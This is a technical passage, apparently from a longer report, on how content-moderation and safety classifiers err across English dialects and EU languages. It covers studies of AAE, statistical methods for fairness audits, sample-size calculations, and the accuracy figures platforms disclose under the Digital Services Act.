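AAE is a dialect common among African Americans, though not all of them use it and some of its speakers are not African American. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained one classifier on about 25,000 labelled tweets and another on about 100,000. They compared errors on held-out tweets in AAE and in "white-aligned" English, meaning English with words typical of areas where mostly white people live:

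| Training data | Dialect | Accuracy | Other tweets wrongly called offensive or abusive | Problem tweets wrongly called "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | AAE | 94.3% | 46.3% | 1.1% |
| 25,000 tweets | White-aligned | 87.5% | 9.0% | 7.9% |
| 100,000 tweets | AAE | 81.4% | 26.0% | 4.2% |
| 100,000 tweets | White-aligned | 82.7% | 4.5% | 30.5% |

The first classifier is more accurate on AAE tweets even though its false alarm rate on them is five times as high. About 77% of the tweets in that collection are labelled "offensive", and the share is higher among AAE tweets, so accuracy depends mostly on how many offensive tweets the classifier catches.

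Both classifiers raise more false alarms and miss fewer problem tweets in AAE than in white-aligned English, as they would if AAE simply raised the scores. If we treat the last two columns as ordinary error rates and assume normal scores with equal spread, the first classifier's classes are about 2.4 standard deviations apart in AAE and 2.8 in white-aligned English. This suggests a large shift in scores and a smaller loss of separation between the classes. The calculation is rough because the first error column includes hate speech that the classifier called only offensive, and "problem tweets" in the larger collection include spam.

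Sap and colleagues then ran the classifiers on tweets without harm labels. In a collection of 56 million tweets, the classifiers labelled AAE tweets offensive or abusive more than twice as often as white-aligned ones. Among tweets from 4,132 survey participants who had stated their race, those by African Americans were 1.5 times as likely to get either label.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found similar differences with simple word-based classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets. They applied each classifier to tweets from users who mostly wrote in black-aligned or white-aligned language. One classifier labelled 17% of black-aligned tweets offensive, compared with 6.5% of white-aligned tweets. Only one classifier assigned a harmful category significantly more often to white-aligned tweets, labelling 0.3%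 of them as racism, compared with 0.1% of black-aligned tweets.

Flag rates alone cannot show that the extra flags are errors, since the two groups might post different amounts of abuse. Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects. Davidson and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by comparing only tweets that contain the same keyword. Among tweets with a form of the n-word that many African Americans use casually, the same classifier classified 58% of black-aligned tweets and 64% of white-aligned tweets as hate speech. Most other differences shrank but remained. Davidson and colleagues accept that a firm answer would need reliable labels for both abuse and race.

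### Newer filters err in different directions

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested three filters that screen prompts for image generators: OpenAI's moderation service, an open classifier from 2022 called NSFW-T, and LatentGuard, from 2024. They had a language model rewrite 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in five English dialects, so every dialect has the same mix of topics. The table gives the share of harmful prompts flagged, then the share of harmless ones:

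| Dialect | NSFW-T: TPR / FPR | LatentGuard: TPR / FPR | OpenAI: TPR / FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 72% / 16% | 37% / 4% | 30% / 0.2% |
| African American | 88% / 32% | 52% / 8% | 27% / 0.1% |
| Chicano | 76% / 44% | 45% / 3% | 28% / 0.2% |
| Singaporean | 74% / 21% | 42% / 9% | 29% / 0.3% |
| Indian | 69% / 16% | 35% / 1% | 30% / 0.2% |
| Jamaican | 73% / 8% | 42% / 6% | 25% / 0.2% |

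Kim and colleagues report no AUCs, but their error rates allow the same rough calculation as for the tweets. NSFW-T's classes are 1.58 standard deviations apart in standard English and 1.64 in AAE, so AAE seems to shift the scores of both classes by nearly the same amount, which a different threshold could mostly correct. LatentGuard's distances are also nearly equal, at 1.45 and 1.46. In Chicano English, however, NSFW-T's distance falls to 0.87, so the filter separates the classes less well, and changing the threshold would not fix that.

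OpenAI's service shows the opposite pattern, missing slightly more harmful prompts in most dialects than in standard English. It flagged only five of the 2,400 harmless prompts in standard English and two in African American English. These counts are too small to show whether dialect lowers the service's scores overall or makes them worse at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. Its detection rate fell by 4.6 points in Jamaican English, and by 2.8 points when Kim and colleagues added random typing errors instead of the dialect, so unfamiliar spelling may account for more than half of the drop. But typing errors barely changed NSFW-T's false positive rate in any of the tests.

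The test prompts are a weakness of the study. Kim and colleagues translated them back into standard English and found little change in meaning or toxicity, but no native speakers checked them. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) warns that machine-written AAE tends to understate the effects of real AAE. It could also overstate them by adding slang as well as dialect grammar. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a plain description of a skateboarder gained the phrase "doing a sick jump trick and stuff".

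Studies of related tasks also suggest that newer models still have this problem. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) describes an emotion classifier whose false positive rate rose from 25% on texts with few AAE features to 60% on texts with many. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models, which score chatbot replies during training, were on average 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences when the text was in African American Language.

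Since 2019, the direction of the error has become less predictable. The early classifiers consistently flagged more AAE, whereas OpenAI's current service rarely flags harmless prompts in any of the five dialects and slightly under-protects some speakers. The evidence on OpenAI's service comes from image prompts. A comparable test of leading guard models would need natural conversations in several English dialects, with harm labels from people who speak them.

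### When the labels differ by dialect

Borkan and colleagues state that their measures assume reliable labels. Sap and colleagues tested that assumption by asking crowdworkers to rate 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each of three conditions. Workers saw only the tweet in one condition, were also told its likely dialect in another, and were prompted to think about the author's likely race in the third.

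Without a dialect or race prompt, workers said "yes" 42.5% of the time when asked whether an AAE tweet could offend anyone. This fell to 33.1% when they were told the dialect and to 30.1% when they were prompted to think about race. When workers were asked whether the tweet offended them personally, only the race prompt had a significant effect. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment shows that the labels depend on what annotators know, but not which labels are right.

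According to Sabadin and colleagues, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English (AAE) as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports that Perspective's scores for anti-Black language matched these annotators' ratings better than those of other annotators.

The effect on an ROC curve depends on which texts the annotators get wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 texts in each of two dialects, 100 of them harmful, and a classifier scores benign texts N(0,1) and harmful ones N(2,1) in both. In one dialect, annotators label 10% of the benign texts harmful:

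| Which benign texts they mislabel | Measured AUC in that dialect | Measured FPR at 1.645 | Adjusted AUC over both dialects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 5% | 0.92 |
| A random 10% | 0.72 | 5% | 0.79 |
| The 10% with the highest scores | 0.98 | 0% | 0.96 |

Random labelling errors make a good classifier look worse than it is. If the annotators and the classifier share a prejudice, for instance because similar annotators labelled the training data, the classifier looks better than it is. All 45 of its false alarms in the dialect then count as correct detections, so no error rate includes the harmless posts that were removed.

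The covariate-adjusted ROC curve (AROC) includes the distorted group curve and also gives it too much weight, because the mislabelled dialect seems to have 190 of the 290 harmful texts instead of half. This problem remains whether all dialects share a threshold or each has its own. The 46.3% false positive rate for AAE may be too low if the labels were already too harsh on AAE tweets that the classifier scored highly.

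A developer could have speakers of each dialect relabel a random sample, then draw the curves with the original labels and with the new ones. The sample must include texts that the first annotators called harmful and texts they called benign, since they may have mislabelled either kind. Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, give a reason not to use a language model for the relabelling. They had three models judge toxicity in 60 language varieties and found that the models were weak on consistency between dialects and even weaker on agreement with people.

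### Assigning writers to a dialect

Both 2019 studies inferred dialect with a statistical model built by Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, who matched geotagged tweets with US census data to find which words are typical of areas with different racial make-ups. The model estimates how much of a tweet's language belongs to each group. Sap and colleagues assigned a tweet to a dialect when the estimated probability of that dialect was above 80%. Davidson and colleagues averaged the estimates over all of a user's tweets and kept only users whose average for one group was 80% or more.

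The inferred probability that a person writes in African American English (AAE) is a poor guide to their race. Sap and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.21 between this probability and self-reported African American race. Some of the mismatch is expected, since many African Americans write little AAE on Twitter. An analyst therefore needs self-reported data to measure how a classifier performs for Black users, and judgments about language to measure how it performs on AAE.

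Random errors in group assignment make the gap between groups look smaller. In the running example, a threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of benign texts in A and 26% in B. If a detector puts a fifth of each language's benign texts in the wrong group, the measured rates are about 9% and 22%, and the measured gap is 13 points instead of 21.

Errors that depend on the wording can have the opposite effect. A strict cut-off selects the texts with the most dialect features, and the emotion classifier made far more errors on those. Davidson and colleagues add that the words which identify a tweet as black-aligned may overlap with the words that annotators associate with abuse. The dialect detector would then select the tweets most likely to trigger the classifier. Treating the density of dialect features as a continuous covariate, with the regression methods that medical researchers use for age, would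 avoid the arbitrary cut-off but not this overlap.

Dialect is becoming easier to detect. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of nine language models and identified whether a reasoning problem was in AAE or standard English with at least 99% accuracy. The problems came in matched pairs, so short natural messages that mix dialects would be harder to classify. The result means that a guard model built on a similar language model probably has dialect information available when it scores a text, whether or not its developer intended that.

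### Should a classifier adjust for dialect?

A developer can adjust for dialect when measuring accuracy without adjusting each writer's threshold. The measurement requires group labels only for a test set, and volunteers can supply their own. It can show whether a dialect needs a different threshold or a better model, and it doesn't affect anyone's posts.

The case for separate thresholds is strongest where dialect mainly shifts the scores. Under the same normal assumption, a higher NSFW-T threshold for AAE could lower the false positive rate for AAE from 32% to 16%, the rate for standard English. The classifier would still catch about 73% of harmful AAE prompts, similar to the share it catches in standard English.

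For Chicano English, the same policy would cut detection from 76% to about 44%. Sabadin and colleagues object to such remedies because lower sensitivity for a dialect also protects its speakers less, and much of the abuse they receive may be in that dialect. Equalising false alarms can also reduce overall accuracy, as it does for cognitive tests. In practice, if software infers the dialect from each message, a person's threshold also changes as they switch styles.

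Setting a separate threshold for each dialect raises a privacy problem because dialect can stand in for race, as it did in both 2019 studies. A platform would have to infer something close to the race of everyone who posts, including people who have not disclosed it. European data protection law generally forbids processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Whether this rule covers inferred dialect may depend on how a platform uses and stores it.

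Explicit group thresholds also invite claims of unequal treatment. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cut-off scores by race on employment tests, even to offset a group difference. That rule doesn't cover content moderation, and dialect is not race, but it shows that a correction meant to equalise errors can count as discrimination. A common threshold is easier to defend formally, even though its error rates may be much less equal across groups.

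Retraining avoids most of these problems because the developer needs dialect labels only for training and test data. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) uses adversarial training to teach a classifier to detect abuse while penalising it for retaining cues to AAE. Kim and colleagues instead changed the training mix. The average false positive gap between the dialects and standard English was 11.5 points for a filter trained only on standard English, and 0.1 points when 1% of the training prompts were in dialect.

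Retraining on so little data would take little effort, but the test was probably too easy. The harmful prompts came from a safety benchmark and the harmless ones from photo captions, and the retrained filters classified nearly all of them correctly, perhaps partly by detecting which source a prompt came from. Retraining still seems a better first remedy than dialect-specific thresholds. Dialect-adjusted ROC curves on independently labelled text could then be used to check whether it has worked.

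## Simulations of how many examples each group needs

Labels from native speakers cost money, so a developer needs to know how few texts per group are enough. Splitting a test set by language or dialect leaves a small sample for each group, and error rates measured on small samples vary by chance. Simulations can measure this variation because the researcher sets the true error rates and can compare the measured rates with them.

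### Gaps between groups with equal error rates

Sabadin and colleagues simulated a classifier with a true error rate of 10% in every language and recorded the gap between the best and worst measured rates. The table gives the average gap over 20,000 runs, in percentage points:

| Number of languages | 50 texts in each | 100 texts in each | 200 texts in each | 400 texts in each | 800 texts in each |
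|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 12.9 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

With ten languages and 100 texts in each, the average gap between the highest and lowest rates is 9.2 points, even though the true rates are equal. A reader would typically see a rate near 5% in one language and near 15% in another, and might conclude that the classifier works poorly for speakers of the second. Using 400 texts per language only halves the average gap, to 4.6 points. With ten languages, the expected gap is about three times the standard error of a single language's rate, and that standard error is 3 points with 100 texts and 1.5 with 400.

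*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) reports the same upward bias in six measures of disparity, including the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest and the average distance from the mean. The bias can also distort comparisons between attributes. If a classifier's accuracy varies equally across 15 age bands and 40 languages, it will tend to look less fair by language, because splitting the same texts into more groups leaves fewer in each.

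### Why the bootstrap interval fails

Sabadin and colleagues tested whether a bootstrap interval around the gap accounts for the noise, using ten languages and 400 simulated test sets per condition. A 95% interval should contain the true gap in 95% of test sets, but when the true gap was 10 points, the bootstrap interval contained it in only 64 to 76% of them. When the true gap was zero, the interval never contained it, because the gap is the highest rate minus the lowest, which cannot be negative, and random resampling almost always produces some gap.

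Lum and colleagues attribute the failure to sampling noise being added twice. The measured rates already contain the sampling noise of the test set, and resampling adds about the same amount again. For ten languages with 100 texts each and a true error rate of 10% in every language, the true gap is 0, the measured gap averages 9.2 points, and the resampled gaps average about 13. The interval is therefore based on gaps that are even more inflated than the measured one.

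Lum and colleagues propose replacing the gap with the variance of the group rates, whose bias has a simple formula. On average, the measured variance exceeds the true variance by the mean squared standard error of the group rates, which an analyst can subtract. In bootstrap samples, the analyst must subtract about twice as much, because resampling adds noise to that already in the data. They tested this on simulated data with 5,000 people in 100 equal-sized groups whose true rates differed. Ordinary bootstrap intervals contained the true variance in 15% of runs, intervals with a single correction in 68%, and intervals with the double correction in 95%.

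The correction also changed the conclusion on real census data, for a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. The uncorrected intervals implied that the true positive rate (TPR) definitely differed between races and between age groups, but the corrected intervals included zero. A drawback of a variance for a safety team is that it doesn't show which group is worst served or what its error rate is.

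### Comparing the gap with shuffled data

Sabadin and colleagues recommend keeping the gap and comparing it with the gap that chance would produce. For false positives, the procedure works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the benign texts in every language, note which ones it flags, and calculate the gap between the highest and lowest false positive rate (FPR).
2. Put all these outcomes in one pile and deal them back to the languages at random, giving each language as many as it had before.
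3. Calculate the gap in the shuffled data.
4. Repeat the shuffle several thousand times. The average shuffled gap is the gap to expect under equal service, and the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one is the p-value.

The analyst does the same with harmful texts to test the gap in misses. Shuffling the two classes together would mix differences in errors with differences in how much harmful text each language has. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, also shuffle within each class when they compare groups of patients.

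As with the bootstrap, the analyst must keep texts from one template or one author together. In the eleven-language hate-speech test, shuffling whole templates made the gap in misses expected by chance about 1.7 times as large as it would be for independent sentences. Since this chance gap shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the 140 or so hateful sentences in each language gave only as much information as about 50 independent ones. Writing more sentences from the same templates would have added little.

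*SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar test to the AUC. It compares a group's AUC with the AUCs of 1,000 random subsets of the same size and with the same share of positive cases. It searches for weak groups in one part of the data and tests them in another, correcting for the number of groups tested.

This comparison is flawed for safety classifiers because a random subset mixes languages, so its AUC is pooled. In the running example, languages A and B both have an AUC of 0.921, but evenly mixed subsets average about 0.90. Both languages would therefore look better than average, and a language with a true AUC of 0.90 would look average. Converting each score to its percentile among benign texts in the same language before drawing the subsets would remove the problem.

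Very small groups also need a different confidence interval for the AUC. *meval* (2025), which describes a software toolbox for comparing subgroups, warns that the standard DeLong interval is unreliable for groups of 50 or fewer and for groups with an AUC of exactly 1. When the AUC is 1, the interval has zero width, even if the group has only three harmful texts. The toolbox uses Newcombe's method in both cases.

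### Sample sizes for a given shortfall

Sabadin and colleagues also simulated how often the test would detect a single language with a higher error rate than the rest. If the error rate is 10% elsewhere, about 200 texts per language give an 80% chance of detecting a language where it is 20%. For the same chance of detecting a rate of 15%, the test needs about 800 texts per language. These sample sizes are roughly the same for 5, 10 and 20 languages.

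A formula for two groups gives similar answers. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, derive the sample needed to detect a difference between two error rates, r₁ and r₂. With equal groups, 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, it becomes

texts per group = 7.85 × (r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)) / (r₁ − r₂)²

The result is 196 texts per group for rates of 10% and 20%, and 683 for rates of 10% and 15%. The simulated figure of 800 is higher partly because picking the worst of many languages requires stronger evidence than comparing two languages chosen in advance.

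Each error rate is estimated only from texts of the relevant class, so to detect 10-point shortfalls in both rates across 17 languages, a developer needs about 3,400 benign texts and 3,400 harmful ones, or 200 of each per language. Detecting 5-point shortfalls takes 13,600 of each. On a platform where 0.1% of messages are harmful, a random sample would have to contain 200,000 messages in a language to yield 200 harmful ones, so developers usually have to search for harmful examples or write them.

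Small groups can make an audit useless without its output showing this. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a "no-power" zone, in which a group is too small for any result to be statistically significant. Roy and colleagues audited simulated models for 16 diseases across 15 patient attributes, such as income and housing. How often an attribute produced a significant result had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the size of its gap, and 0.78 with that gap divided by the smallest gap the data could detect. Whether an audit finds a significant difference for an attribute therefore depends partly on how much data there is for it.

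### An audit with twelve harmless clips

Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, ran into this limit when auditing a real moderation system, MTikGuard, which classifies TikTok videos from their images, speech and on-screen text. They used a version they rebuilt from the published description. The test set, part of the TikHarm collection, has 790 clips, 200 of them harmless. Software confidently identified the language of all but 74 clips.

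| Language | All clips | Harmless clips | Wrongly flagged | FPR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 482 | 142 | 14 | 9.9% | 6% to 16% |
| English | 234 | 46 | 4 | 8.7% | 3% to 20% |
| Unknown | 74 | 12 | 2 | 16.7% | 5% to 45% |

The FPR for clips of unknown language is nearly twice the English rate, a gap of 8 points, but it is based on only two false positives. With one fewer, the rate would have been 8.3%, the lowest of the three groups. Even if the true FPR were 10% in all three groups, the expected gap between the highest and lowest measured rates would be about 9.5 points, more than Subasi and Chudziak found.

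Their test gave a p-value of 0.59, and they estimate its power at about 11%. If the true rates equaled the measured ones, about eight in nine audits of this size would miss the difference. An audit of this size would reach 80% power only if the classifier flagged 45 to 50% of harmless clips of unknown language. Detecting an 8-point gap requires about 270 harmless clips in each group, according to the formula for two groups. A test set with the same proportions as TikHarm would need about 18,000 clips to include 270 harmless ones of unknown language.

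Subasi and Chudziak did find a significant difference earlier in the system, where they could use every clip. MTikGuard cuts each clip's text after 64 word pieces, and Vietnamese needs more pieces than English for the same number of characters. The typical Vietnamese clip keeps 57% of its text, and the typical English clip keeps 76%. The difference is only just significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.042), and they haven't shown that it changes any decision.

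Comparing scores instead of flags can also reduce the number of examples needed. In the running example, benign texts in B score one standard deviation higher than in A. With a common threshold that flags 1% of benign texts in A, detecting the difference in FPR takes about 110 benign texts per language, while detecting the difference in average score takes about 16. The average can show a general shift between languages, but it cannot establish the error rate at a high threshold, which depends on the few highest scores.

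### How accurately the adjusted curve can be estimated

The covariate-adjusted ROC curve (AROC) is an average over groups, so it suffers less from small groups than the gap does. Janes and Pepe tested it on 5,000 simulated datasets at each sample size, with two groups and a fairly weak marker. The harmful and benign means were 0.9 standard deviations apart in one group and 0.7 in the other. They calculated thresholds by counting within each group and used the bootstrap for the intervals:

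| Cases and controls, each | Bias at 5% FPR | Interval coverage at 5% FPR | Bias at 20% FPR | Interval coverage at 20% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +6% | 87% | +2% | 97% |
| 200 | +10% | 92% | +1% | 96% |
| 500 | +2% | 95% | 0% | 95% |
| 1,000 | +2% | 94% | 0% | 95% |

The biases are percentages of the true value, so at an FPR of 5%, where the true AROC is 21%, a bias of 10% adds only about two percentage points. Random error is the larger problem. Janes and Pepe's variance formula implies a standard error of about 9 points with 100 cases and 100 controls, and about 3 points with 1,000 of each.

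The poor results at a 5% FPR come mainly from the controls. In the smallest datasets, one group has 70% of the cases but only about 30 controls, so its threshold for a 5% FPR depends on the one or two highest control scores. By the same formula, estimating the thresholds accounts for about four fifths of the AROC's variance at a 5% FPR, compared with a little over half at 50%. If the controls had the same mix of groups as the cases, the total variance at 5% would be 38% lower with no extra data. A safety team should therefore collect benign texts mainly in the languages that most of its harmful texts are in.

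A regression model for the control scores helps most at low FPRs, where counting controls is least precise. At a 5% FPR, it cut the variance of the AROC by 39% with 100 cases and controls and by half with 1,000, the same reduction as doubling the dataset would give. At a 50% FPR, it cut the variance by about a fifth. These are best-case figures, because Janes and Pepe generated normal scores and then fitted a normal model. In a separate simulation with a continuous covariate, the estimate at a 5% FPR was 14% too high on average with 100 cases and controls, even though the model was correct.

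### False positive rates of 1%

Almost all traffic is benign, so moderation systems often have to run at a much lower FPR than 5%. A classifier with an FPR of 1% still flags 10,000 of every million harmless messages. The precision of a measured FPR depends on the number of false alarms behind it, and at 1% these are rare. Suppose a test finds exactly the expected number:

| Benign texts in the group | False alarms | 95% interval for the FPR |
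|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.2% to 5.4% |
| 400 | 4 | 0.4% to 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

With 100 benign texts, the chance of seeing no false alarms is 37%. Estimating the rate to within 0.2 points takes about 9,500 benign texts per language, or about 160,000 across 17 languages. Detecting the difference between an FPR of 2% in one language and 1% in another takes about 2,300 benign texts in each, by the formula of Singh and colleagues.

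Uncertainty about the threshold also makes the share of harmful texts caught (the TPR) uncertain. In language A of the running example, the TPR at a 1% FPR is 37%. With 1,000 benign texts, uncertainty about the threshold alone gives a margin of about 9 points either way, compared with 5 points at a 5% FPR. High benign scores are sparse, so the estimated threshold can vary a lot between samples, and many harmful texts score in the range over which it varies.

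A platform can measure a low FPR without labelling every text. If 0.1% of messages are harmful, a random sample of 10,000 contains about 10 harmful messages and 9,990 benign ones. To estimate the FPR, reviewers need to read only the 100 or so messages that the classifier flags and count the benign ones. This does not work for the TPR, because the harmful messages that the classifier misses are among those that nobody reads.

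Pooling benign texts from all languages in one regression model saves data too, but a wrong assumption in the model causes a larger relative error when the target FPR is lower. Suppose the model assumes a standard deviation of 1 for every language, but benign scores in one small language have a standard deviation of 1.3. In that language, a threshold meant to flag 5% of benign texts will flag 10%, and one meant to flag 1% will flag 3.7%. More data does not correct this error, because the model still assumes the wrong standard deviation. A check on fresh texts would detect it fairly easily, since 500 benign messages would produce about 18 false alarms at the 1% threshold instead of 5.

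More flexible models reduce the risk. In *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve*, a flexible Bayesian method recovered the true AROC across six kinds of simulated data, three of which break the assumptions of a linear model, with samples starting at 50 cases and 50 controls. But no model can learn the shape of the upper tail of a language's score distribution from a sample with almost no high scores.

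### When only the average is measurable

Janes and Pepe recommend the AROC for studies too small to estimate each group's curve precisely. In moderation, this can happen when benign texts are plentiful in every language but harmful ones are scarce. Suppose a developer has 1,000 benign texts and 20 harmful ones in each of 17 languages, and the classifier works as well in every language as it does in language A. At a 5% FPR, the true TPR is 64%. The margin of error for the estimated TPR is about 22 points either way for a single language, but about 5 points for the AROC, which uses all 340 harmful texts.

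The AROC could hide a complete failure in one of these languages. If the classifier did no better than chance there, it would catch 5% of that language's harmful texts, and the AROC would fall from 64% to 60%, a change smaller than its margin of error. The language's own results would still show the failure, because the classifier would catch about one of the 20 harmful texts instead of 13. A developer who publishes an AROC from small groups should publish each group's counts too.

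Neither the AROC nor the counts would reliably reveal a moderate shortfall. If the true TPR in one language were 44%, as in language C, the classifier would catch about nine of the 20 harmful texts in that language. But when all 17 languages have a true TPR of 64%, the lowest measured rate is also about 44% on average. Distinguishing a real shortfall of this size from chance would take at least 100 harmful texts in each language.

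## What deployed systems disclose about accuracy by language

Platforms can measure their classifiers on real traffic, which outside researchers rarely see. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) makes platforms publish some of the results. Article 15(1)(e) requires online services, except small ones, to report indicators of the accuracy and possible rate of error of their automated moderation. Under Article 42(2)(c), very large platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) must also break these indicators down by the EU's 24 official languages.

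### What the official template asks for

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) contains the spreadsheet that platforms have to fill in. They must report accuracy (the share of decisions that are correct), precision and recall (the true positive rate, or TPR), both overall and for each language. They must also report how many moderation measures they took by automated means alone in each language. The false positive rate (FPR) appears only in a list of examples that platforms may discuss in a free-text field.

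A post that contains several languages counts under the language of the part that breaks the rules. For example, a German video with offending English subtitles counts as English. If only the images break the rules, the post is left out of the language figures.

A correctly completed template would reveal more than it seems to. Suppose a platform publishes the first four rows of this table for two invented languages, E and F:

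| | Language E | Language F |
|---|---|---|
| Automated removals | 1,000 | 200 |
| Precision | 90% | 90% |
| Recall (TPR) | 60% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| *Derived:* correct removals | 900 | 180 |
| *Derived:* harmful texts | 1,500 | 600 |
| *Derived:* all texts | 140,000 | 44,000 |
| *Derived:* FPR | 0.07% | 0.05% |

In E, 900 of the 1,000 removals (90%) are correct. These 900 are 60% of the harmful texts, so there are 1,500 harmful texts. The classifier missed 600 of them and wrongly removed 100 benign texts. Those 700 errors are 0.5% of all decisions, so there are 140,000 texts in total.

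Readers would then have each language's operating point and the mix of languages among both harmful and benign texts. They could calculate that overall recall is 51%, and that it would fall to 36% on a platform where 80% of the harmful texts were in F. They still couldn't draw an ROC curve, because the template includes results at only one threshold for each classifier.

The calculation works only if all the figures describe the same texts, which is doubtful because the Commission instructs platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content". Removed posts exclude everything the classifier left up, including its misses, so a platform that checks only removed posts can estimate its precision but not its recall or false positive rate.

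### The first standardised reports

Very large platforms first used the template in their reports for July to December 2025, published in February 2026. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the reports of the eight largest social media platforms in the EU. Only four gave accuracy figures by language: Facebook and Instagram for all 24 languages, LinkedIn for 22 and X for seven. (One passage describes LinkedIn as reporting by country, which contradicts the rest of the paper.) Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

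Accuracy figures by country are a poor substitute for figures by language. A figure for Belgium combines posts in Dutch, French and German, and can look acceptable even if the classifier fails in one of them. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of content, or can't because of the type of content. Without that information, a company couldn't set a threshold for each language either.

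The overall figures already show how differently the platforms measure accuracy. Given accuracy, precision and TPR, the harmful share p of the texts behind them follows, and then the false positive rate:

p = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − TPR + TPR × (1 − precision) / precision)

FPR = p / (1 − p) × TPR × (1 − precision) / precision

The last two columns of the next table come from these formulas and appear neither in the platforms' reports nor in the paper:

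| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall (TPR) | Implied harmful share | Implied FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | under 2% | under 0.03% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | under 2% | under 0.05% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 7% | 0.1% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 74% | 11% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | impossible | impossible |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 96% | 62% |
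| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | 75% | 0.6% |
| YouTube, user content | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | 1% | under 0.001% |
| YouTube, adverts | 0.9770 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | 59% | 6% |

Facebook and TikTok have nearly the same precision, but their implied false positive rates differ by a factor of more than 2,000. Facebook's figures seem to describe something like ordinary traffic, with little harmful content, while TikTok's describe a collection that is almost entirely harmful. We therefore can't tell from precision which platform has the better classifier.

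Snapchat reported 94% precision, 95% recall and 84% accuracy. These figures cannot all come from one set of decisions, because that precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least 89%, even allowing for rounding. Snapchat may have averaged figures from several systems or countries. Snap later published its *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026), so the numbers may have changed.

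YouTube's accuracy of 98.9% on user content is about what a system that removed nothing would achieve, because about 1% of the texts are harmful. The recall of 0.15% is so low that YouTube may be using an unusual definition. YouTube also reported ranges instead of averages, so its row is less certain than the others.

Rounding also makes the error rates uncertain. Facebook's accuracy cannot be exactly 100% if it misses 48% of harmful content, so the rounded figure gives only an upper limit on its false positive rate. For TikTok, rounding alone leaves the implied rate anywhere from about 42% to 100%.

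None of these platforms' figures determines an ROC curve. If Facebook's curve is concave, its AUC could be anything from 0.76 to almost 1. The figures that Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X gave for individual languages do not determine ROC curves either.

### Later checks, appeals and reviewers

The trade site Global Dating Insights reports that TikTok's systems handled 93.8% of all violating content without human review, and that later checks confirmed 97.6% of those decisions. These percentages are identical to the recall and precision in TikTok's report. The "recall" therefore seems to be the share of known violations that automation handled alone, which excludes violations that nobody found. If so, the 62% in the table is not the share of non-violating TikTok posts that get removed, and TikTok has not published a true positive rate in the usual sense.

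An older edition of X's *DSA Transparency Report*, from before the common template, uses the numbers of appeals and successful appeals in each country to indicate the possible rate of error. If the reversals were right, dividing successful appeals by removals gives a minimum for the share of removals that were wrong, and therefore a maximum for precision. This ratio cannot give a true or false positive rate, because it leaves out the harmful posts that stayed up and the benign posts that nobody challenged.

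Appeals can also create a false difference between languages. Suppose a classifier wrongly removes 1,000 posts in each of two languages, and reviewers reverse 90% of the wrong removals that are appealed. If writers appeal 20% of these removals in the first language and 5% in the second, the platform will record 180 successful appeals in the first and 45 in the second. The classifier will appear to make a quarter as many wrong removals in the second language, perhaps only because its speakers couldn't find an appeal form in their own language.

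Reviewed samples avoid that problem, but they require reviewers who can read the language. According to *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), by the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, Facebook and Instagram together have 2,961 moderators who speak Spanish and 1,923 who speak Portuguese, but three who speak Estonian, two who speak Latvian and one who speaks Maltese. The Spanish and Portuguese speakers also handle content from outside the EU. Unless Meta has other reviewers, its accuracy figures for Maltese depend on one person's judgment, or on labels from people who may not know the language well or software that may handle it poorly.

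### Volumes without errors

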